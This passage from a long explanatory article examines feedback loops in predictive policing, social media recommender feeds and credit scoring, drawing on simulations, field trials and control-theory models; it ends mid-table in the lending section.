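Makers of forecasting software object to the Oakland study's choice of drug crime, and they also say that they do not use arrest data. HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, relied on property and violent crimes that victims report. The use of victims' reports is a strong objection to the patrol loop. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which victims and witnesses made about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. If crimes that officers found themselves were 6% of the records in Oakland's two busiest areas, the urn calculation would make the first area's share of patrols only about 0.4 percentage points too high.

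But that calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this assumption with a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of those victims had told the police.

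The differences in reporting rates are large enough to reverse the ranking of two districts. Usaquén had 180 victims per 1,000 residents and Kennedy had 130, but only 13% of victims in Usaquén reported the crime, against 28% in Kennedy. The police would therefore have heard from about 23 people per 1,000 in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey, then removed the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of data and used it to pick the 50 most dangerous kilometre-wide squares on each of 189 days. The test favoured the model, because the artificial crimes followed the same kind of process that it assumes. With all crimes in the data, the model placed about the right number of hot spots in every district. When the data included only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20% of the hot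 spots it should have had and Kennedy 126%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be picked as a hot spot.

One possible correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth in most cases, but the model often placed them in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, where 13% of crimes are reported, a square with three crimes has a 66% chance (0.87³) of having no reports, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. If one crime is reported, the correction turns it into almost eight. A better correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require a representative survey in hundreds of small areas.

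Patrols do not affect the data in this simulation, so the error is there from the start and does not grow. In a real department, the error would combine with the patrol loop, and the two can offset each other. In an urn model of two equally populated areas with the crime and reporting rates of Usaquén and Kennedy, Usaquén should receive 58% of the patrols, but reports alone would give it 39%. If discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, its share settles at 59%, because the loop's bias towards the area with more crime happens to make up for the missing reports. Swapping the two reporting rates raises that share to 85%. A department could not tell these two cases apart from its records alone.

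Poor or minority areas do not necessarily report the smallest share of crimes. In the American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44%. The link between neighbourhood disadvantage and reporting varied with the type of crime.

Policing may affect how often people report crime, in which case reports are no longer an independent channel. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, makes the probability of a report depend on trust in institutions. A reform that improves trust can then raise recorded crime while actual crime stays the same. Recorded crime could also fall without a change in actual crime. If residents stop reporting because the police never come, the forecasts fall and even fewer patrols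 arrive, which is a reinforcing loop. If heavy-handed patrols discourage reports, the lower forecasts also reduce patrols, but victims in that area have lost their way of asking for help.

A department can look for such distortions without a survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes grouping areas with similar crime records and flagging any area whose reporting pattern differs from the rest of the group's. The method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records, so a flag is only a reason to examine them more closely.

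### Forecasting methods that enlarge small differences

In the urn, equal crime rates lead to a lock-in rather than a runaway. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that a runaway can occur when a learning algorithm makes the forecast. FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) describes a simulation of two districts with equal crime and no reports from residents, in which one district starts with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When patrols followed each district's share of recorded crime, the split did not change. When the forecast came from naive Bayes, a simple and widely used classification method, the district that started with 80% had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

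Even when the two districts started equal, every patrol ended up in one of them. Each district received all the patrols in five of the ten runs, which took from 75 to more than 400 weeks. Logistic regression, another standard method, behaved the same way. FRA attributes this to the tendency of learning algorithms to treat random variation as a pattern. The loop then amplifies the pattern, so part of the gain comes from the forecasting method rather than from crime in the city.

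The simulation also varied how visible crime was to officers. Without reports, all patrols could end up in the district with less crime if its crimes were easier to see. This error is plausible in a real city, where drug dealing on a street corner is more visible than fraud in an office.

A second simulation applied an earthquake model like PredPol's to 25 neighbourhoods and sent most patrols to the five with the highest forecasts. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five began with 50% more recorded crime. The estimated rates for those five rose during the first year while the others fell, and the pattern then held through the second year apart from random fluctuations. The model also came to overestimate crime in the top five when the historical records were accurate. Cleaning the old data is therefore not enough if the program keeps collecting new data in the same few places.

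FRA had some success with regularisation, a mathematical penalty that keeps forecasts from becoming extreme. It also recommends better reporting and Ensign and colleagues' discarding method, preferably in combination. The simulations were fully automated, but a real commander can ignore the forecast, which may limit the runaway unless officers trust the program too much or share the bias in its records.

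In *FairSense* (2025), She, Biswas and colleagues examined which assumptions matter most. They closed the loop around a forecasting model from the Bogotá study and ran it with 105 combinations of settings. In hot spots, 80% to 100% of crimes were discovered, compared with 20% to 50% elsewhere. They measured unfairness as the average relative difference between districts in over-policing due to the forecasts. Averaged over all combinations, it rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end.

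The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, and the rate inside them explained about 5%. Part of this difference arises because the team varied the outside rate over a wider range, but the regression coefficients imply that a one-point change in the outside rate still had almost three times the effect of a one-point change in the inside rate. Crimes discovered outside the hot spots play the same role as residents' reports in the urn, since they add data from places the forecast left out. Sending patrols there involves a trade-off, because the fairer settings also led to fewer discovered crimes in total.

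### Algorithm days and analyst days in Los Angeles

Field trials do not rely on invented crime rates, as the simulations do. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports one trial in Los Angeles and another in Kent, England. The Los Angeles trial covered three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly selected to be either the algorithm's or a police analyst's, and the officers did not know which they had.

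The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant gain over the analysts. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, explain that only the reduction with the algorithm's maps was significant. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' maps did.

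The 2018 paper also compared arrests on the two kinds of days. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people arrested did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but more crime happened there too.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in analysts' boxes | In the algorithm's boxes |
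|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the fall in Foothill was statistically significant. These results are evidence against the worry that officers who enter a box chosen by an algorithm immediately start arresting more minority residents than they otherwise would. They do not rule out a small effect, and the data do not include stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues also point out that arrests could be equally biased on both kinds of days. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers who wrote these papers as affiliated with PredPol, which is a reason to want independent replication.

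### Why comparing days cannot detect the loop

A feedback loop works through the crime records, which algorithm days and analyst days in the same division share. Suppose patrols on algorithm days in January add crimes to the database for one neighbourhood. In June the algorithm learns from those crimes, and an analyst drawing a rival map presumably consults them too, so any distortion that has accumulated by then affects both maps.

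The problem can be written as an equation. Let y(t) be the share of arrests on day t that involve minority residents:

y(t) = m + B(t) + s · z(t)

Here m is the starting share, B(t) is the distortion that has built up in the records, and s is the immediate effect of using the algorithm's map. z(t) is 1 on algorithm days and 0 on analyst days. Because a random draw spreads both kinds of days over the same months, the average of B(t) is about the same for each. Subtracting the average share on analyst days from the average share on algorithm days therefore leaves s and removes B(t), the quantity a runaway would increase. If minority residents' share of arrests had risen from 70% to 80% over the trial on both kinds of days, both averages would be about 75% and the comparison would show no difference.

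The trial's input data also made a strong patrol loop unlikely, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) similarly used offences whose reporting depends less on police presence. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime in that trial fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Deterrence as large as Pittsburgh's could stop the complete runaway in the urn example with nearly equal crime rates, but a department cannot rely on achieving it, since a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

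To measure the loop, researchers would have to assign whole districts to one method for a year or longer. They would need a log of patrol time, separate records of discovered and reported crime, and a repeated victim survey to show whether crime itself had changed. The Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and Shreveport trials were designed to measure crime reduction, and none of them had all these features. One group of researchers that simulated the loop knows of no real-world data that could validate simulations like theirs, and they consider it ethically questionable to run a system in harmful configurations to collect such data. The strength of the loop in a working police department therefore remains uncertain, though its mechanism is well understood.

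### Deployments and the law

Evidence on the accuracy of deployed systems is mixed and hard to compare. Brantingham and colleagues write that the Los Angeles algorithm predicted twice as much crime as the analysts did. In Pittsburgh, a simple moving average of past crimes captured more crime on average than more elaborate models, including the PredPol type. In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. Each forecast covered a small box during a single shift, so a low rate is unsurprising, and a fair test would compare it with the rate for boxes chosen by simpler methods. Still, almost every visit an officer made on the program's advice would have been to a place without a matching reported crime.

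Los Angeles ended its PredPol programme in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. The Dutch government also discontinued SyRI, a system that identified people at risk of committing welfare and tax fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to privacy.

In 2022, FRA reported that Dutch police were still using another system, CAS, which divides the whole country into 125-metre squares and colours them by predicted risk. FRA also described Precobs as one of the most widespread systems in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Precobs looks for signs of professional burglars who may soon commit another burglary nearby. In August 2025, the British government announced plans for an AI-based crime map of England and Wales by 2030.

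Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban generally does not cover programs that forecast where burglaries will occur, because they make no prediction about an individual.

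The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. But FRA noted that the high-risk category in the Commission's original proposal left out place-based policing, and the final list of high-risk uses in law enforcement also concerns individuals. A program that retrains on the results of its own patrols can therefore fall outside both the ban and the rule on feedback loops. FRA recommends that users assess such algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards. A single check before launch could miss the loop. In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol had the best average scores while its patrols became less even.

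## Recommender feeds that learn from the reactions they cause

A social media feed can change the tastes it measures, whereas in most models of the patrol loop, patrols change the records of crime but not the crime itself. The feed is run by a recommender system, which predicts how likely each user is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. It then trains on the resulting clicks, likes and viewing times. If a post also changes what its reader likes, the system must next predict the reactions of someone with slightly different tastes.

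### One user and one topic

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, reduce this loop to one equation. A user's opinion on a topic at step t is a number x(t) between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for strong interest or agreement. The feed shows an item with stance r(t), and the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) · x(t) + α · r(t)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one item shifts the user's position. The feed shows r = 1 to users whose position is above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else, on the assumption that people react most to content from their own side.

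With α = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.51 moves to 0.559 after one step and to about 0.94 after 20. A user who starts at 0.49 falls to about 0.06 in the same 20 steps, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.88. The size of the initial gap hardly matters. A user who starts at 0.501 also reaches about 0.94, because the feed shows a barely interested user the same content as an enthusiast.

Opinions drift in the model because the feed shows people a more extreme version of what they already think. If the feed matched each user's opinion exactly, with r = x, the equation would give x(t+1) = x(t) and opinions would not change, so personalisation alone does not cause the drift.

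### Random items and their price

De Pasquale and colleagues weaken the loop by having the feed, with probability ε, show an item drawn uniformly at random from the whole range of stances. These random items have an average stance of 0.5, so a user above the midpoint sees an average stance of 1 − ε/2 and settles around that value instead of at 1. A user below the midpoint settles around ε/2.

To work out the price, the model needs a formula for engagement, the general term for clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement rises with the match between opinion and item, and for simplicity they make it proportional to x · r. On a scale from 0 to 1, this formula conflicts with the feed's own rule, since a user at 0.3 would engage most with an item at r = 1. Measuring both numbers from the midpoint removes the conflict:

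engagement = (2x − 1) · (2r − 1)

Engagement is now 1 when a user at one extreme is shown an item from the same extreme, and −1 when the item is from the opposite extreme. Once opinions have settled, average engagement is (1 − ε)², as long as few users cross the midpoint.

| Random items (ε) | Where opinions settle | Gap between the two camps | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 1 | 1 | 100% |
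| 10% | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 25% |

Engagement falls faster than the gap because random items draw fewer reactions and users with more moderate opinions also react less to items that match their opinions. In this model, a company that earns money from engagement profits from users having extreme opinions, whether or not anyone at the company intends it. In De Pasquale and colleagues' own simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, repeated 200 times, polarisation and engagement also both fall as ε rises.

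Random choice is a crude way to add diversity. A ranking program could instead choose the posts with the highest predicted engagement, provided every viewpoint gets a minimum level of exposure. It could then pick an unfamiliar viewpoint that suits the user in other respects, such as a political argument from a football podcast for a football fan. De Pasquale and colleagues expect this to reduce engagement less than random items would.

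The remedy depends on some doubtful assumptions. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, and that someone whose friends all agree may not change much after seeing a more varied feed. The equation also assumes that people's opinions move towards whatever they see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that some field experiments found that more exposure to the other party's content reduced polarisation, while others found that it increased it.

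### Users and creators who leave

Users may leave if the feed serves them badly, as in Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the sampling loop. In De Pasquale and colleagues' version, group 1 has 495 users and group 2 has 505, and the feed has something to recommend to 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers replace them, joining each group in proportion to its current share.

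Let p be group 1's share of the users, and suppose the feed makes one decision about everyone in each round. Group 1 loses 0.6p and gets back a fraction p of all the places that became free:

Δp = −0.6p + p · [0.6p + 0.5(1 − p)] = −0.1 · p(1 − p)

This is the urn's equation for two areas with unequal crime, except that it isn't divided by the number of balls, so this loop does not slow down with time. On the average path, group 1 has 263 users after 10 rounds, 112 after 20 and 43 after 30.

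Under the rules De Pasquale and colleagues give, group 1 shrinks on the average path until it disappears. They describe an end state in which one group keeps a small, stable share, but that would require some newcomers who join regardless of who is already there. Group 2's initial lead of ten users does not affect the outcome, since group 1 would shrink even if it started with 900.

Meanwhile, the share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% at the start to 50% after group 1 leaves. A manager who watched only this average would conclude that the feed had improved.

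A post near the top of the feed gets reactions partly because of its position. Those reactions raise its predicted appeal, which keeps it near the top. A post that nobody saw has no reactions, so in the training data it looks much like a post that people saw and ignored. Early popularity is therefore valuable, which is one reason people buy fake reactions from click farms.

De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three creators and 210 users. The scores show how much each group likes each creator's work.

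| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A feed that gives all users their best match sends 95% of the exposure to creator 1 and 5% to creator 2. In the model, creators with much less than 10% of the exposure usually leave, and at 5% creator 2 has about a 0.5% chance of staying. After creator 2 leaves, the best score available to group 3 drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

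A guaranteed minimum exposure can prevent this, but a flat minimum also forces creator 3's work on people who do not want it. De Pasquale and colleagues get a better result from a minimum that rises with demand for a creator's work. Even so, to give creator 2 a safe 15% of the exposure, the feed has to include about 21 users from group 2, who each get 0.4 instead of 0.9. They lose about 11 points in total each round, while the ten people in group 3 gain 7. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance in the long run, but in this example it lowers the total by about 4 points a round.

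The platform can enforce such a minimum with a balancing loop. Suppose a group of creators is due 10% of a day's exposure and has received 3% by noon instead of 5%. The ranking program raises their scores in proportion to the two-percentage-point shortfall, and the boost fades as they catch up. This is the thermostat's principle of making the correction a multiple of the measured error. Because only the day's total counts, the program can also wait for the hours when the creators' posts suit the people online.

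### The feed as an optimal controller

A more ambitious approach is to write everything the platform cares about into a single cost and compute the feed that minimises it. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, did this in March for a network of users with opinions on several topics. Each opinion responds to the user's neighbours, the user's inner beliefs, related opinions and the recommendations. The cost rises with

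- extreme opinions,
- departures from where opinions would settle without the feed,
- strong recommendations, and
- differences between what connected users see.

Engagement, again the product of opinion and recommendation, reduces the cost. Mariano and Frasca prove that a unique best feed exists, and that it brings opinions to a steady state, if

(weight on extremity) + (weight on departure) > (weight on engagement)² / (4 × weight on strong recommendations)

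Where weights differ between users or topics, this formula uses the largest engagement weight and the smallest value of each other weight. Because the engagement weight is squared, a company that doubles it has to quadruple either the weight on strong recommendations or the sum on the left to keep the same margin.

A case with one user shows why the guarantee fails. Let opinions run from negative to positive, with the user's inner belief at 0. The opinion x changes at the rate −2x + u, so under a constant recommendation u it settles at u/2, halfway between the belief and the feed. Give extremity and departure a combined weight of 1, strong recommendations a weight of 1 and engagement a weight of w. The cost at any moment is

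x² + u² − w · x · u

The condition holds for w below 2. To keep the opinion at x, the feed has to go on recommending u = 2x, which costs

x² + 4x² − 2w · x² = (5 − 2w) · x²

If w is above 2.5, this number is negative and falls further as x grows. There is then no best feed, because for any feed, a more extreme one has a lower cost. If w is between 2 and 2.5, the condition is broken and stability is no longer guaranteed, but the best feed for this user is still stable.

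With several topics, the failures vary more. In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, a feed with the lowest cost exists but lets an opinion grow without limit. In another, feeds can approach the minimum cost but never reach it. In a third, the cost is exactly zero whenever the feed recommends an exaggerated copy of the user's current opinion, however extreme that opinion has become, so the cost does not penalise the drift.

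In July, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* added a penalty on the mismatch between recommendation and opinion, (u − x)². Expanding this penalty gives a term −2ux, which rewards agreement just as the engagement term does. In the one-user case, the guarantee still ends at w = 2, regardless of the penalty's weight. The paper also found two failures when users' inner beliefs are not zero. A constant correction for those beliefs may leave the instability in place, or no such correction may exist. Mariano and Frasca recommend that platforms treat their conditions as "design guardrails" when choosing weights.

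Their September paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, constructs the feed for weights that meet the condition. The best version of this feed may need the opinions of everyone in the network to choose a single recommendation. Versions that use only local information are more practical but perform worse.

All three papers assume that the platform knows its users' opinions and how the users influence one another. They also let the controller recommend a stance of any strength, whereas a real feed can show only posts that someone has written. An unstable real feed would therefore push opinions to the extremes of the available content and hold them there, much like a saturated control loop.

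### Plentiful feedback on a substitute target

A feed's controller receives huge numbers of reactions within seconds, and these measure engagement fairly directly. The loop may be working very well by the company's target. The fault is that engagement is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as what users would choose on reflection or what the public needs from its sources of news. People can pay attention to things they do not want more of, as drivers do when they slow down to look at a crash.

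This makes the problem different from the police department's in the urn model, where the target was sensible but the channel was distorted. Ensign and colleagues' discarding rule corrects the channel. A similar correction to a feed would improve its estimates of engagement and so help the company pursue the wrong target more efficiently. De Pasquale and colleagues note that even perfectly accurate predictions of what users want would not distribute attention fairly, because a slightly higher score can move an item to a much better position.

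A new target would not be enough either. If a company decided to serve its users' considered interests, the distortion in its click data would become an obstacle, because it could learn little about those interests from clicks. The company could ask users directly, but answers would be fewer and slower than clicks. It could also build a sensor for some harmful property of posts. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposes a sensor of this kind that turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking.

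Choosing the property is then a political decision. A feed that reduced hostility between parties might also hide justified anger, and someone has to decide how to weigh these effects. Mariano and Frasca's weights make such choices explicit but provide no way to settle them.

### What X's algorithm promotes

Researchers can measure what a feed shows people more easily than how it affects them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited Twitter with automated accounts, which logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022 and each time collected the first 50 tweets from the algorithmic feed and the first 50 from the chronological one. The comparison isolates the algorithm's selection, but an automated account has no opinions to change and reacts to posts only if programmed to.

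*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which users increasingly see only one side. These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the one-user model, at least on those services.

Gauthier and colleagues studied several hundred real users of X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, these users installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and their chronological feeds. The extension collected about 268,000 posts from each type of feed.

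| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

X's algorithm clearly favoured posts that had drawn many reactions, as the models assume. Its political selection fits the models less well. In the one-user model, each camp sees only its own side, but on X the conservative share of political posts rose for Democrats, from 5.4% to 9.3%, as well as for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. The algorithm did promote activists from a user's own side more strongly, as expected.

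The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the accounts that a user chose to follow also repost other people's content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that in February 2023, participants' chronological feeds contained about 7,400 accounts that they followed and 4,800 that they did not. The algorithm had presumably shown some of the reposted content to the people who reposted it.

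### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The best-known experiments on opinion took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises two more experiments, one that reduced posts from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts. Neither had an effect on polarisation. Many readers took these results, published in 2023, as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on opinion.

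Switching off an algorithm tests only whether its influence is reversible. Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's algorithm both on and off, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch. The table gives the effects of switching, in standard deviations, compared with users who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

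| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, combined | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No effect | No effect |

Gauthier and colleagues found that, among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They found no such effect among users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. That comparison had about three times as many participants, so a lack of statistical power is unlikely to explain the difference.

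The researchers found a likely mechanism in the accounts people followed. Of the users whom the experiment switched to the algorithm, 11.7% then followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. New follows carry over into the chronological feed, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for users who had been switched than for those who had stayed.

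In control terms, the list of accounts a user follows is memory inside the feedback loop. Switching off the algorithm stops new suggestions but leaves that list unchanged. This could explain Meta's null results even if its algorithms had influenced users earlier.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may differ in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not observe, such as how much they want to control what they see. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

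Users as a group moved slightly in one direction and hostility between the parties did not change, which does not resemble the polarisation in the one-user model. X's selection of posts in 2023 may have reflected its owner's preferences or what happened to be popular, and a different platform could push people the other way or not at all.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways at once, so comparing the two is a poor way to find out which content polarises people. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the feed. *Science* published their study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

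The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use and then seven of treatment. Participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser. A browser extension sent their feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the treatment.

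The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds, in the other. The extension did not remove any posts, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that this was because of concerns about censorship.

| Compared with a control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
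| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a two-point shift on a 100-point scale sound large, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. Still, effects in opposite directions from two separate experiments are better evidence than one significant result. Most participants noticed no change in their feed, so they probably did not just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

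The preprint reports no significant loss of engagement, but the study was too small to rule out losses that would matter to a platform. When the extension moved hostile posts down, users liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those are drops of about a sixth and more than a third. If they are not real, this repair would lose much less engagement than random items do in the one-user model.

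Political posts as a whole drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile posts drew no more than moderate political ones. A feed that ranks by engagement may therefore spread hostility simply because it promotes political posts. If so, a company could reduce hostility by choosing different political posts, without showing fewer of them.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the complete algorithm had no effect on hostility, which is compatible with this experiment. X's algorithmic and chronological feeds may have contained similar amounts of hostile content, or changes in other content may have offset the effect of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues show that a feed can alter hostility when a controller acts on it directly. Their experiment was not designed to measure how much of today's hostility comes from feeds.

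### Why a short trial sees little of the loop

The evidence is strongest on amplification, since X's algorithm measurably changed what people saw. The results on opinion depend on the platform, the outcome and the direction of the change. The models' central prediction, that small effects grow over repeated passes through the loop, remains largely untested.

Gauthier and colleagues came closest to observing the loop. They traced roughly one cycle, in which exposure led users to follow new accounts and those follows changed the feed. They did not establish whether the changed feed led to further follows, or whether opinions kept changing after seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth one day after the treatment ended and do not know how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in that final survey.

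Other loops run outside the experiment. X trains its algorithm on the reactions of all its users, and creators write for all of them, so a few thousand participants don't change the algorithm or what creators write. Treated users and controls face the same trained algorithm and supply of posts. If years of ranking by engagement had led creators to write angrier posts, both groups would see those posts, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change. The Los Angeles patrol trial had the same problem because of its shared crime records.

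A trial's result can also depend on when it is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a switch to a chronological feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. A ten-day or even a seven-week trial could therefore give a result that would not hold a few months later.

To observe the training loop, a platform would need to keep a group of users on a separate copy of the algorithm, train that copy only on their reactions, and follow them for a year or more. To include creators in the experiment, it would need a group with its own supply of content, such as the users of one language. The experiment cannot be done with browser extensions, which rearrange posts after the platform has selected them, so it depends on the companies that own the feeds.

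## Credit scores when refused applicants leave no repayment record

A video feed records its users' reactions within seconds, but a lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower repays. If the lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. It breaks even when 80% repay, so it lends to any group with an estimated repayment rate of at least 80%. A group is a set of applicants the scoring model treats alike, such as people under 25 with no earlier loan. Each year 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender adds their results to 20 older records.

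| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 90% | 70% |
| Older records | 15 of 20 repaid | 17 of 20 repaid |
| Estimate | 75% | 85% |
| First-year decision | Refuse all | Lend to all |
| New records | None | 70 of 100 repaid |
| New estimate | 75% | 72.5% |
| Later decisions | Refuse all | Refuse all |

After a year, the lender refuses both groups, correctly for B but wrongly for A. It lost 50 units (4 × 30 − 70) by lending to B before it stopped. Refusing A costs it 50 units of profit (90 − 4 × 10) every year, and this loss never appears in its accounts.

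The error for group B shrank from 15 percentage points to 2.5, a loop gain of one sixth. The error for group A stayed at 15 points, a loop gain of 1, so this is a lock-in rather than a runaway. Checking the model's accuracy on granted loans would not reveal the error, because nobody in group A received a loan.

Bad luck in a small sample is enough to make a lender shut a group out permanently. If a group's true repayment rate is 90%, there is a 4.3% chance that 15 or fewer of its first 20 borrowers repay, which puts the group below the lender's cut-off. With 200 early records, the chance of falling below the cut-off is negligible. Small groups and newcomers to credit are therefore most at risk, even if the lender has no prejudice against them.

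### Loans that lower the borrower's score

Lending more freely would bring back the missing feedback, but a loan can also harm the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this harm as a change in the borrower's credit score. They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. If the applicant repays with probability p, the expected change is

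75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A bank is usually more cautious than that, because a default costs it much of the sum lent while a repayment earns it only the interest. With a loss four times the profit, the bank needs p to be above 80%. Between two thirds and 80%, a loan raises the applicant's expected score but loses money for the bank. Below two thirds, it hurts both of them.

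Suppose a minority group has 100 applicants. Twenty each have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20 have a 75% chance, and the remaining 60 have a 50% chance. The bank knows these probabilities and approves the safest applicants first.

| Applicants approved | Average score change across the group | Bank's profit from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | +14.25 | 5 |
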